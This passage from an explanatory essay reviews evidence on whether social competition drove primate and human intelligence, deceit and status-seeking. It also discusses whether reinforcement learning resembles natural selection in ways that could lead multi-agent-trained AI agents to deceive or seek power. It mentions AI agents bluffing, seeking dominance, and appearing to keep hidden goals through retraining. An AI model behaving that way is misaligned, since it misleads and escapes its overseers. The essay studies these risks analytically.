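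Dunbar and Shultz argue that the Machiavellian hypothesis in particular can't explain why primates live in close groups. If companions mainly exploit each other, an animal would do better to leave. Hoofed mammals that gather on rich pasture also have many chances to steal from each other, but they don't have Machiavellian habits or large brains.

The first of these points isn't decisive, because the hypothesis needs only some outside reason for living together, such as predators. Humphrey assumed that each animal gains from keeping the group intact. The comparison with hoofed mammals is a stronger objection, because it suggests that living among rivals is not enough and that lasting relationships also matter. This fits with evidence that monogamous birds and mammals tend to have larger brains than their relatives, even though a pair offers few chances for scheming. Dunbar and Shultz think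 coordinating with a partner may be the demanding part.

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, gives rivalry an even smaller role. He associates brain growth with living in large groups as the main defence against predators. He finds that substantial growth was possible only in species that ate more fruit, which on his account supplied the energy for larger brains, and that the human lineage followed a similar course.

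There is less evidence from human ancestors. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* disagrees with the diet studies and calls the support for ecological causes in human evolution relatively weak. It reports that the skull capacity of human ancestors was associated with how harsh and variable their climate was, but says that population density mattered much more. Higher population density could mean more competition, but also more people to learn from.

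Fossils can at least show how fast brains grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. They found that brains grew mostly within species, not in jumps from one species to the next, and grew faster in more recent lineages. We would expect a feedback loop like Humphrey's to produce this acceleration, but a loop in which knowledge accumulates could produce it too.

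### Are animals with bigger brains more intelligent?

All these studies use brain size in place of intelligence because researchers can't give the same intelligence test to a hundred species, and can't test extinct ones at all. This is partly justified because larger brains tend to have more neurons, at least in comparisons between species. But elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans and use more of the tissue to run their bodies. Many researchers therefore prefer a measure that adjusts for body size.

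The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for a mammal of its weight. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the quotient ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in a different order from their cognitive ability. The quotient can also rise because the body gets smaller, with no change in the brain.

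Neanderthals rank above modern humans in absolute brain size but below them in brain size relative to body size. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses adult figures of a 1.44 kg brain and a 66 kg body for Neanderthals, and a 1.31 kg brain and a 51 kg body for modern humans. These give an encephalization quotient of 5.3 for Neanderthals and 5.9 for modern humans. We can't tell from either measure which species was more intelligent.

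The raw measurements can also be unreliable. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses of cognitive evolution*, compared data on more than 1,000 bird species and found that estimates of brain and body size varied substantially between datasets. A study's conclusion about social life or diet may therefore depend partly on which dataset it used.

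### An energy budget for the human brain

Comparisons across species also can't easily explain a single unusual lineage. González-Forero and Gardner instead asked what kinds of challenge would produce a brain and body of human size, given the energy needed to grow and maintain brain tissue. They modelled a population of females whose bodies consist of brain tissue, reproductive tissue and all other tissue. Brain tissue lets a female learn and remember skills, which help her obtain the energy to grow and reproduce. In the model, evolution shapes how females divide their energy between the three kinds of tissue at each age.

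The females obtain energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body of *Homo sapiens*.

| Type of challenge | Whose skills count | Share in the best-fitting mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual against nature | About 60% |
| Cooperative | Two partners against nature | About 30% |
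| Competition between individuals | One individual against another | About 0% |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | About 10% |

These percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face, so the 30% for cooperation doesn't mean that cooperation explains 30% of the growth of the human brain. In the model's reconstruction of human evolution, ecological challenges make brains larger and social challenges make them smaller. Partners can rely on each other's skills, so each can manage with a smaller brain that uses less energy.

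The effects of competition between individuals, which the Machiavellian hypothesis emphasises, depended on how quickly the benefits of extra skill tail off. Competition produced brains larger than ours on bodies smaller than ours if the benefits tailed off slowly, but made brains smaller if they tailed off quickly. When rivals had large brains, competition could also make energy so hard to obtain that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females evolved to reproduce early instead.

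Gavrilets and Vose got nearly the opposite result, and much of the difference probably comes from what the winners receive. In their model, winners gain matings, and losing a contest doesn't leave a male with less energy to grow his brain. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, winners gain energy for brain growth. Because the later model contains only females and no contests for mates, it can't rule out a runaway process driven by males. It also has no lasting alliances, so it omits much of what primatologists mean by social complexity. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis "an illustrative starting point".

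The mixture of challenges is also inferred from brain and body sizes, not from direct evidence of how early humans lived. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) say they know of no data on ancient time use that could be used to check it. The model does reproduce facts that the researchers did not use to choose the mixture, including much of the timing of human childhood. Those facts need explaining because giving priority to brain growth keeps people small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer, as McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution*.

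A later version of the model casts doubt on an assumption shared by almost every theory in this debate, that selection directly favoured larger brains. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed evolution step by step, whereas the earlier version calculated only its end point. He reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without such selection. In the model, selection directly favours only the number of ovarian follicles close to ovulation, which determines fertility. Under certain conditions, including a challenging environment, mutations that add such follicles also tend to enlarge the brain, so larger brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility.

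This result depends heavily on how González-Forero built the model. He kept the chance of survival constant and made fertility depend directly only on follicles, so a cleverer individual can't gain by escaping a predator or outmanoeuvring a rival for a mate. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that future versions could add direct benefits of intelligence. They also found that the simulated history of *Homo sapiens* matches the fossils fairly well, but that the brain of *Homo habilis* swings implausibly between about 400 and almost 1,000 grams. The model makes a by-product explanation credible without showing that it is correct. As in the 2018 version, however, neither competition nor cooperation expands the brain, which is the finding that matters for premise 1.

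### Learning from others

In both versions of the energy model, brains reach human size only if the environment is hard and the benefits of skill tail off slowly, so that young people who already know a good deal still gain a lot by learning more. Culture could have this effect, because people surrounded by skilled others can keep learning from them long after they would have run out of useful discoveries to make alone.

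According to the cultural brain hypothesis, this kind of learning is the main cause of brain growth. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues modelled the idea mathematically in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their model, as people add to a shared stock of skills and knowledge, selection favours brains that can acquire and store more of it. Better learners then pass on more to the next generation, so the stock grows further. This is a feedback loop like Humphrey's ratchet, except that individuals copy a neighbour's new skill instead of being threatened by it as they would be in an arms race.

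Dunbar and Shultz doubt that culture can explain primate brains in general. Complex cultural traditions are common in a few species and absent from most, whereas brain size varies gradually across primates. They also find a poor match in the archaeological record, where tools stay much the same for very long periods while brain size changes. But they accept that culture explains why humans have achieved so much more than other primates. This matters for the analogy because AI developers are more interested in human abilities than in those of monkeys.

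Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed another alternative, the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, in 2007. They named it after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the role of teaching and joint activity in children's thinking. They allow that competition may have driven the evolution of primate intelligence in general, but they attribute what is distinctive about human thought to cooperation, including the ability to pursue a goal with someone while both know that they share it. If they are right, premise 1 may hold for monkeys and apes but fail for the step from ape to human, on which the comparison with advanced AI depends.

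González-Forero and Gardner's results are compatible with part of this idea. In their best-fitting mixture, people work with a partner in 40% of challenges, including those where they compete against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this much cooperation could have shaped how humans think, even if it didn't make their brains larger.

Baimel and colleagues tried to test the cultural account directly against the Machiavellian one, with 280 children aged about 3 to 7 in Vancouver. In their game, a proposer divides four stickers between two baskets. A responder takes one basket, and the proposer keeps the other. Each child first watched two adults play three rounds, and the researchers varied what the children saw. The child then took over as proposer for four rounds against the same responder.

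| Condition | What the child saw | What a child who copies would do | What would earn the most stickers | Even splits in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A screen hid the split and the choice | No model to copy | An even split, unless the responder turns out to be generous | 62% |
| Even | The proposer split 2–2 | Split evenly | An even split | 91% |
| Nice | The proposer split 3–1 and the responder took 1 | Split unevenly | An uneven split | 28% |
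| Selfish | The proposer split 3–1 and the responder took 3 | Split unevenly | An even split | 28% |

The Selfish condition separates the two accounts most clearly. A child who used what the responder had just revealed would split the stickers evenly and keep two, while one who copied the adult's 3–1 split would keep only one. Most children copied, exactly as often as in the Nice condition, where the same split earned them three, so the responder's behaviour made no visible difference at first. They adjusted a little over the four rounds, but even in the last round, what they had seen the adult proposer do influenced them more than their own experience did.

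The researchers also measured mentalizing, the ability to work out what other people know, want and intend. Humans evolved this ability to outwit others, according to the Machiavellian account, or to learn from them, according to the cultural one. Before each split, the adult proposer performed irrelevant actions, such as tapping and shuffling the stickers. Children who were better at mentalizing copied fewer of these actions, which suggests that they learned more selectively. They weren't reliably better at winning stickers.

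This is good evidence that young children don't turn first to strategy, even in a competitive game with real prizes, but it is weaker evidence about evolution. Copying an adult is a sensible way for a four-year-old to approach an unfamiliar game, regardless of what enlarged our ancestors' brains. The demonstrator was also still present when the children played, which tends to encourage imitation, and all the children came from one city. Baimel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrower hypothesis than Byrne and Whiten's, which also covers managing alliances.

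On the cultural account, people can still manipulate each other, but they have to learn the local norms before they can exploit them. If so, strategic manipulation should become more common with age and experience, and an experiment on children under seven would miss much of it.

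## Did social competition also make humans deceitful and hungry for status?

Premise 2 of the argument says that competition within groups made people inclined to deceive, manipulate and seek power. An inclination is harder to study than an ability, and someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. A good poker player, for example, may be honest away from the table. Records of primates fooling each other therefore support only part of the premise. The rest needs evidence about when deceit benefits the deceiver, what people want, and how their companions respond when they go too far.

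### A catalogue of tricks

Much of the evidence on deception among primates comes from a questionnaire that Whiten and Byrne sent to other primatologists in the 1980s, most of them drawn from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society. Their first collection includes some records in which they doubted that the behaviour was meant to deceive or that it fooled anyone. They kept these so that other researchers could debate them. They published a larger catalogue in 1990.

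Many of the records describe hiding. In one, from the primatologist Hans Kummer, a female hamadryas baboon took 20 minutes to move about two metres, without getting up, to a place behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, something the adult male who led her unit often didn't tolerate. From his resting place, the leader could see her tail, back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* retells another well-known case, in which a chimpanzee heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him and got rid of his fearful grin before turning round.

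Raw counts of recorded deception are misleading because researchers watch some species far more than others. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992) adjusted for this and still found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and especially in chimpanzees and bonobos. It found none in lemurs and their close relatives. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compared the records with brain measurements from 18 species (the species count is from *Machiavellian Monkeys*, Zimmer, 2004). It found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, after adjusting for how much each species was observed. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

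This is good evidence that the capacity for deceit correlates with a large neocortex, though it can't show what made the neocortex grow. It is much weaker evidence that large-brained species are more inclined to deceive. Byrne and Corp attribute deception to rapid learning and extensive social knowledge, and Byrne expected that they would have found a similar pattern for cooperative skill if they'd had a measure of it. A species that deceives often might be keener on cheating than other species, or just quicker to notice an opportunity.

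The records are almost all anecdotes, and the observers had to judge what an animal intended. One record describes females who pretend to be interested in grooming a mother when they really want to touch her infant. The visible behavior is only that a female grooms a mother and then touches her infant. The observer wondered whether experienced mothers were fooled at all. Whiten and Byrne also worried about bias. They asked whether chimpanzees, already famous for deception, were really special or whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

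Bates and Byrne defend the use of anecdotes in *Creative or created* because animals do creative things too rarely for standard observation to catch them. But they require that an experienced observer write the record immediately, and that researchers draw conclusions only when several records show the same behaviour in similar circumstances. These rules should exclude careless reports, but they can't correct for an expectation that most observers share.

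### Fooling others without reading their minds

Kummer's baboon seemed to know what the leader could see. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, looked for the same skill in four captive groups of macaques. High-ranking males sometimes disrupt the matings of lower-ranking ones, so a pair has a reason to hide. The researchers put up screens of various designs, including one with peepholes, and recorded 965 sexual interactions between females and males ranked below the top male. Only 14 took place near a screen, 6 on the side hidden from the top male and 8 on the side he could see.

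Both male and female rhesus macaques did stay farther from the top male when they mated than at other times, though. They could have learned this from consequences alone, if he interrupted nearby pairs more often than distant ones. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues count this distancing as the simplest level of tactical deception. A more advanced deceiver understands what another animal can see, and the most advanced tries to change what the other animal knows.

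They think most of the evidence for monkeys and fish fits the simplest level. The evidence also includes experiments on brown lemurs, so the lack of lemur records in the early catalogue doesn't show that lemurs can't deceive. The long-tailed macaques made little use of the screens here, but in other experiments the species has shown some understanding of what others can see. They may have a more sophisticated capacity and still rely on a simpler habit.

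Chimpanzees are better candidates for sophisticated deception. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, studied Santino, a chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo who threw stones and pieces of concrete at visitors. At the start of the 2010 season, he made aggressive displays, and each time the guide moved the visitors back before he could throw. About three hours later, he walked calmly towards the group with two pieces of concrete. He stopped to pick an apple out of the water, took a bite, and threw suddenly once he was in range. He later hid projectiles under heaps of hay near the visitors' area.

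Osvath and Karvonen think Santino was planning ahead, but he could have done so without any idea of what the visitors believed. They distinguish understanding that a psychological state lies behind someone's behaviour (mind reading) from predicting what someone will do in given circumstances (behaviour reading). Santino may have known only that people back away from a displaying chimpanzee and stay put when the chimpanzee is eating an apple. In 2012, Osvath and Karvonen said no single study had given unequivocal evidence of mind reading in nonhuman animals. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues were more willing to accept that apes manipulate what others know.

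In either case, an animal can keep using a trick simply because it brings food, a mate or a better throw. Whether such animals become more deceitful over time depends on how often deceit benefits them.

### Why cooperation invites deceit

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that cooperation, as well as competition, creates opportunities for deceit. An animal that helps only those who help in return will refuse to help a known cheat, but it may still help one that hides its cheating.

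In their model, players meet in pairs over many rounds. Helping costs a player *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*. Players come in three types:

- Conditional cooperators try to help only partners who also help.
- Honest defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help, but pay a cost *d* to hide the fact, for example by waiting until nobody is watching.

Cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a fraction *s* of their interactions with them. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*, so they help deceivers in a fraction *s* + *q*(1 − *s*) of interactions.

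When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, each of them earns *b* − *c* per round. A rare deceiver earns *b*[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)] − *d*, and deceivers spread if this exceeds *b* − *c*. McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. With these values, a cooperator earns 1 and an honest defector earns 0.3. If hiding reduces a deceiver's payoff by *d* = 0.1, deceit spreads only when deceivers go unrecognised more than two-thirds of the time. A deceiver earns 0.8 if unrecognised half the time and 1.16 if unrecognised 80% of the time.

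If deceivers go unrecognised at a constant rate of 80%, they eventually replace the cooperators and have nobody left to exploit. Hiding their defection still puts them at a disadvantage, so defectors who don't hide it replace them, leaving neither cooperation nor deception.

Deception can last only if it pays less as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson think this is realistic, because cooperators who meet more deceivers should get better at spotting them. In the simplest version, *q* equals 1 minus the deceivers' share of the population. With the same values as before, average earnings per round are:

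| Population | Conditional cooperator | Tactical deceiver | Honest defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all cooperators | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 75% cooperators, 25% deceivers | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 50% cooperators, 50% deceivers | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 25% cooperators, 75% deceivers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Deceivers do better than cooperators when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at half deceivers and half cooperators. Everyone then earns about a third of what cooperators would earn without deceivers. The share of cooperators rises to about 68% if hiding lowers a deceiver's earnings by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

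The model assumes that individuals give up less by pretending to cooperate than by cooperating. If they gave up more, even a deceiver nobody ever recognised would do worse than a cooperator, and deceit couldn't spread. Lying can put the liar at a disadvantage, because deliberate deception takes mental effort and can make the liar visibly nervous. McNally and Jackson mention the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved for this reason, since people who believe their own story give fewer signs that it is false. On that theory, selection could produce people who mislead others without intending to.

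McNally and Jackson also tested whether more cooperative species deceive more. They scored 24 primate species, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They compared these scores with the 1990 catalogue and later reports of deception. Species with higher scores had higher rates of deception, even after McNally and Jackson controlled for neocortex size, shared ancestry and the number of papers about each species. The result was statistically significant for free-ranging animals alone (*p* = 0.010) and with captive animals included (*p* = 0.005).

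Neocortex size had no significant effect in this analysis, which seems to contradict Byrne and Corp. But with only 24 species, the estimate for free-ranging animals was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The data are also mostly anecdotes, and the analysis crudely scores cooperation as present or absent. McNally and Jackson present the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis.

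If the hypothesis is right, deceit can arise from trust as well as rivalry, because deceivers can benefit when others are willing to trust them. An example is the version of the lamp-and-books game in which both agents could gain from a deal.

### Why do most signals stay honest?

Deception is rarer in nature than honest communication. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to opposing forces of selection that keep most signals within a species honest. The main reason is that a signal helps a liar only while others respond to it, and they will stop responding if it misleads them too often.

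How often an animal can send false signals before others stop responding depends on how much the others lose by ignoring a genuine one. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of food by fleeing from an alarm call, and the equivalent of 100 units by ignoring a call about a real leopard. Fleeing is worthwhile if more than 1% of calls are genuine, so a monkey that wants to clear others away from some fruit could give many false alarms before they stopped fleeing. If they would lose only 2 units by ignoring a genuine signal, they should stop responding once fewer than half the signals are genuine.

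Primates that live together can remember who misled them. If they stop helping the deceiver, it could lose far more than it gained from the trick. Humans can also tell others about a liar, so someone who cheats one partner may lose several. When people can choose their partners, a reputation for honesty is itself valuable.

The effect of punishment is less straightforward, because a thief can avoid being punished by not stealing or by hiding the theft better. McNally and Jackson say the general logic of their model also applies to cooperation that depends on punishment, so stricter enforcement can select for better concealment if the group is bad at detecting it. Punishment favours honesty most clearly when hiding a theft is difficult or takes a lot of effort.

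Moser and colleagues suggest that hunting may be part of the reason humans are so good at lying. They searched descriptions of 326 societies for cases of people luring animals with false signals and found them in 145. A Chukchi hunter in Siberia, for example, would wear a sealskin hat, move like a seal and scratch the ice with a tool fitted with seal's claws until he was close enough to throw his harpoon. If deceiving prey helped shape human cunning, social competition isn't the only source of our capacity for deceit. But the survey can't show whether people first became good at deceiving prey or each other. People who were already good at fooling each other could have used the same skill in hunting.

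### Dominance and prestige

The other half of premise 2 is about power. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished status that people obtain by threat or force (dominance) from status that others freely grant for skill or knowledge (prestige). They linked prestige to learning. If a novice defers to an expert hunter, the hunter is more likely to let the novice stay close and learn from him.

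The distinction between prestige and dominance matters because someone who wants prestige may pursue it by teaching, hunting well or sharing food. Prestige brings influence, but other people can withdraw it. An AI agent that sought prestige would be less worrying than one that sought dominance, at least while people could judge its work accurately.

The best evidence on whether status brought evolutionary benefits comes from a 2016 paper by von Rueden and Jaeggi. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders and farmers. The studies measured status by physical size or strength, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included number of wives, births and surviving children.

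Higher-status men had greater reproductive success overall, with a correlation of 0.19, so status accounted for about 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success. Von Rueden and Jaeggi had thought the link might be weaker among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, but it was about the same for foragers (0.18), people who grew crops in garden plots (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). The correlation was higher for herders (0.29), but not significantly. The kind of status made little difference either.

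For males of other primate species, the equivalent figure was 0.80. Both numbers are on a transformed scale that researchers use to combine studies, where 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The comparison isn't exact, because the primate data cover only mating success. But the gap is large, which suggests that rank gives human males a much smaller reproductive advantage.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi couldn't separate dominance from prestige. For example, people may fear a large man, but they may also prefer him as a leader or an ally. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes research that measured the two separately among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Both dominant and prestigious men had more children within marriage and more extramarital affairs, but only prestige was also associated with fewer deaths among a man's children. Among the BaYaka, who are foragers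 in central Africa, men didn't need wealth to have several wives. *Polygyny without wealth* found that men who were more popular in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and that men with several wives had more living children for their age.

### How could people come to want status for its own sake?

Natural selection can make people want status for its own sake, even if they don't know that it helps them have children. Some men might seek status only when they can see an immediate benefit, while others enjoy having it. The benefits often arrive late and unpredictably, such as when an ally helps in a fight years later, but men who enjoy status will keep pursuing it in the meantime. If they have more children as a result, and their children inherit some of their desire for status, the desire will become more common.

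Even a weak correlation could have this effect fairly quickly. Suppose men average four surviving children, with a standard deviation of three, and the number of children correlates with status at 0.19. Suppose also that the desire for status correlates with actual status at 0.3, and that genes account for 30% of the variation in desire. If the desire affects reproduction only through men's status, its average strength rises by about 0.006 standard deviations per generation:

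0.19 × (3/4) × 0.3 × 0.3 × (1/2) ≈ 0.006

The final factor of one half accounts for the genes children inherit from their mothers, on whom this selection doesn't act. At that rate, the average desire would rise by one standard deviation in about 4,000 years.

All of these figures except the 0.19 are invented, and the calculation assumes that status causes men to have more children, which Von Rueden and Jaeggi's data can't establish. Healthy men might have both more status and more children, and a man with many children might gain status through the relatives and allies they bring. The studies also didn't measure how much men wanted status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude only that the results are consistent with an evolved basis for pursuing status. Their data don't cover women, who may pursue status for different reasons.

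But if status did increase reproduction, the calculation implies that people should be much hungrier for status than they are, because human evolution has lasted far longer than 4,000 years. Pursuing status must therefore have had disadvantages too.

### Keeping would-be rulers in check

Those disadvantages most likely come from other people. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers stay egalitarian because they act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They ridicule him, ignore his orders or move away, and in extreme cases they expel or kill him. This works because a few weaker people can defeat a strong one if they cooperate. Boehm thought foragers still wanted to dominate others but also resented being dominated, and that most people would accept equality if it protected them from someone else's rule.

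Groups may also restrain people long before they become tyrants. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, hunters aren't allowed to brag about their success, as Jaeggi explains in *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016). A good hunter can still benefit from his skill, but he can't easily use it to claim authority over others.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi list coalitions of this kind among the possible reasons why status gives men less of a reproductive advantage than it gives other male primates. They also suggest that people depend on each other more for food, and that women may have more choice of partners. But the results are similar for foragers and farmers, which limits how much Boehm's coalitions can explain. High-status men evidently still have more children where coalitions stop men from giving orders. The coalitions may only make generosity and skill better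 routes to status than force.

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham thinks such coalitions changed human nature as well as human behaviour. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguished reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with chimpanzees, people are very low in reactive aggression but capable of a great deal of planned violence. He argues that language allowed group members to conspire to execute violent bullies, and that over many generations this removed genes for reactive aggression from the population.

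We can't observe how often prehistoric groups executed people, so the evidence for the theory is indirect. For example, modern humans have flatter faces and smaller differences between the sexes than earlier humans did, but those changes could have other causes. Even if Wrangham is right, his account is only partly reassuring, because execution is itself planned aggression and it removes people whose ambitions are obvious. A coalition would find it much harder to stop someone who waits, builds alliances and hides a wish for power.

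The evidence therefore supports a more limited version of premise 2. Group life probably gave people a capacity for deceit and a desire for status, but it also favoured honesty, generosity and resistance to bullies. Selection seems to have produced conditional strategies, in which people cooperate, lie or compete for rank depending on how easily others can detect cheating, choose different partners and punish someone stronger than themselves. If AI agents respond to similar pressures, their designers would have to get those conditions right, and reducing the number of rivals would not be enough.

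## Does learning from reward work like natural selection?

According to premise 3, multi-agent training puts AI agents under a pressure like the one that social competition put on our ancestors. This premise depends on Leibo and colleagues' claim that evolution and learning share many of the same principles. For some simple learning rules the resemblance is exact, because the same equation describes how a type of animal spreads through a population and how an action becomes more probable in a single agent. But the equation doesn't specify who gets the reward, what counts as success or what happens to an agent that fails, and all of these affect whether agents learn to deceive.

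### A population of bluffers

The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. Let *x* be the share of a population that uses some strategy, *f* the average payoff of that strategy, and *F* the average payoff across the whole population. Then:

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − *F*)

A strategy's share of the population grows only if the strategy does better than average, and it grows faster when more individuals already use the strategy, because more of them are reproducing.

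Suppose an animal can signal honestly or bluff. It gains 1 from an honest signal. If it bluffs, it gains 3 when the listener believes it and loses 2 when the listener catches it. If listeners catch a fraction *d* of bluffs, bluffing yields 3(1 − *d*) − 2*d* = 3 − 5*d* on average, which is more than honesty yields when *d* is below 0.4.

Suppose 10% of the animals are bluffers. If listeners catch 20% of bluffs, a bluffer earns 2 and the population averages 1.1, so the bluffers' share changes at a rate of 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = +0.09. If listeners catch 60%, a bluffer earns 0 and the population averages 0.9, so the rate is 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09.

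In a population, each animal keeps one strategy for life without learning, and the payoffs represent how that strategy affects its number of offspring. At 20% detection, bluffers make up half the population after about 2.2 units of time and 90% after 4.4. At 60% detection, they fall from 10% to 1% in 2.4 units. If detection rose as bluffs became more common, as in McNally and Jackson's model of deceit, bluffing would stop spreading once detection reached 40%.

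### One agent learning to bluff

A single agent that bluffs at random 10% of the time can take the place of the population. Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a simple model of learning follows the replicator equation if each adjustment is very small. The model is a version of a theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s.

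After each action, the agent makes that action more probable by an amount proportional to the payoff. If the action's probability is *p*, the payoff is *u* and the step size is *α*, the probability rises by *α* × *u* × (1 − *p*), and the probabilities of the other actions shrink to make room. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, states the rule for payoffs between 0 and 1, so the payoffs here need rescaling. Adding 2 and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a believed bluff, 0.6 for an honest signal and 0 for a caught bluff. With a step size of 0.01, one attempt has these effects:

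| What happens | Rescaled payoff | Change in the probability of bluffing | How often, if listeners catch 20% | How often, if listeners catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signal | 0.6 | −0.0006 | 90% | 90% |
| Bluff, believed | 1 | +0.0090 | 8% | 4% |
| Bluff, caught | 0 | 0 | 2% | 6% |
| Average change | | | +0.00018 | −0.00018 |

Dividing the average change by the step size gives ±0.018. That is one-fifth of the ±0.09 in the animal population, because rescaling divided the payoffs by 5.

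Getting caught doesn't make this agent any less likely to bluff. When bluffing declines, it is because the agent keeps earning reward for honest signals and so chooses them more often. The agent's behavior depends on how well bluffing is rewarded compared with its other options, so a designer could reduce bluffing by rewarding honesty more as well as by catching more bluffs.

The match between the two cases makes sense because drawing a random animal from a population in which 10% bluff is mathematically the same as drawing a random action from a policy that bluffs 10% of the time. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that one can therefore treat an evolving population of animals that never learn as a single agent learning through self-play.

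The result holds only over a fixed stretch of time and for vanishingly small learning steps. With larger steps, an agent whose first few bluffs succeed can end up bluffing habitually, even where honesty would earn more reward. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin found that their learning model matched the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Otherwise, probability matching also affected learning. In probability matching, a learner tends to choose an option about as often as that option yields a reward, instead of always choosing the best one.

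Still, the connection holds for more than one learning rule. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, studied rules under which some aspect of a learner's performance can be expected to improve from one period to the next. They found a large variety of such rules, all related to the replicator equation.

Learning from reward can also fail in the same way as the replicator equation. In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, strategies that follow the equation circle around the balanced solution without reaching it, as Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) explain in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*. Garrido-Merchán simulated two agents that learned rock-paper-scissors by a closely related rule. After 2,000 steps, one agent's chance of playing rock had drifted from 40% to about 14%, further from the balanced one-third.

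The equation also can't produce a new strategy, since a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Populations get new strategies from mutation, and agents get them from exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues warn that an agent may never learn a complex but rewarding behaviour because it takes too long to stumble on it. An agent that starts from random weights might therefore never discover an elaborate lie, though this concern may not apply to a language model already trained on text about many lies.

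### Slow to start, slow to stop

Developers usually train large neural networks with some form of policy gradient, which adjusts the network's weights in the direction that most increases expected reward. The network gives each possible action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the basic version of this method with the replicator equation and finds that the policy gradient has an extra factor, the action's current probability. An action the agent rarely takes therefore has little influence on what it learns.

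With only two actions, the basic method changes the probability of bluffing at 2*x*(1 − *x*) times the replicator rate. At a 10% share, that makes the rate +0.0162 when listeners catch 20% of bluffs and −0.0162 when they catch 60%. The sign is the same as before, but the speed is very different, especially for rare behaviour:

| Initial share of bluffing | Time to reach 50% under the replicator equation | Time to reach 50% under the basic policy gradient |
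|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

These times assume that listeners always catch 20% of bluffs. The units are arbitrary, since a larger step size would speed up either method, so the useful comparison is how much the times grow down each column. Starting from 0.1% instead of 10% makes the replicator equation take about three times as long and the policy gradient about 77 times as long.

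Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where an agent wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, the agent almost never showed tails, so it was slow to learn that tails now won. It did much worse when the researchers added a useless third option, forfeiting the round. They fixed the problem with a one-line change to the algorithm that removes the extra factor. In simplified versions of poker and another card game, the change brought agents closer to a stable solution, and did so faster.

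The same slowness could be mistaken for evidence of premise 4, that motives survive later training. Under the basic method, an agent that nearly always bluffs will be slow to become honest, even after honesty starts to earn more reward. An observer might think the agent was attached to bluffing or protecting a hidden goal, when it only had a habit that the algorithm corrects slowly.

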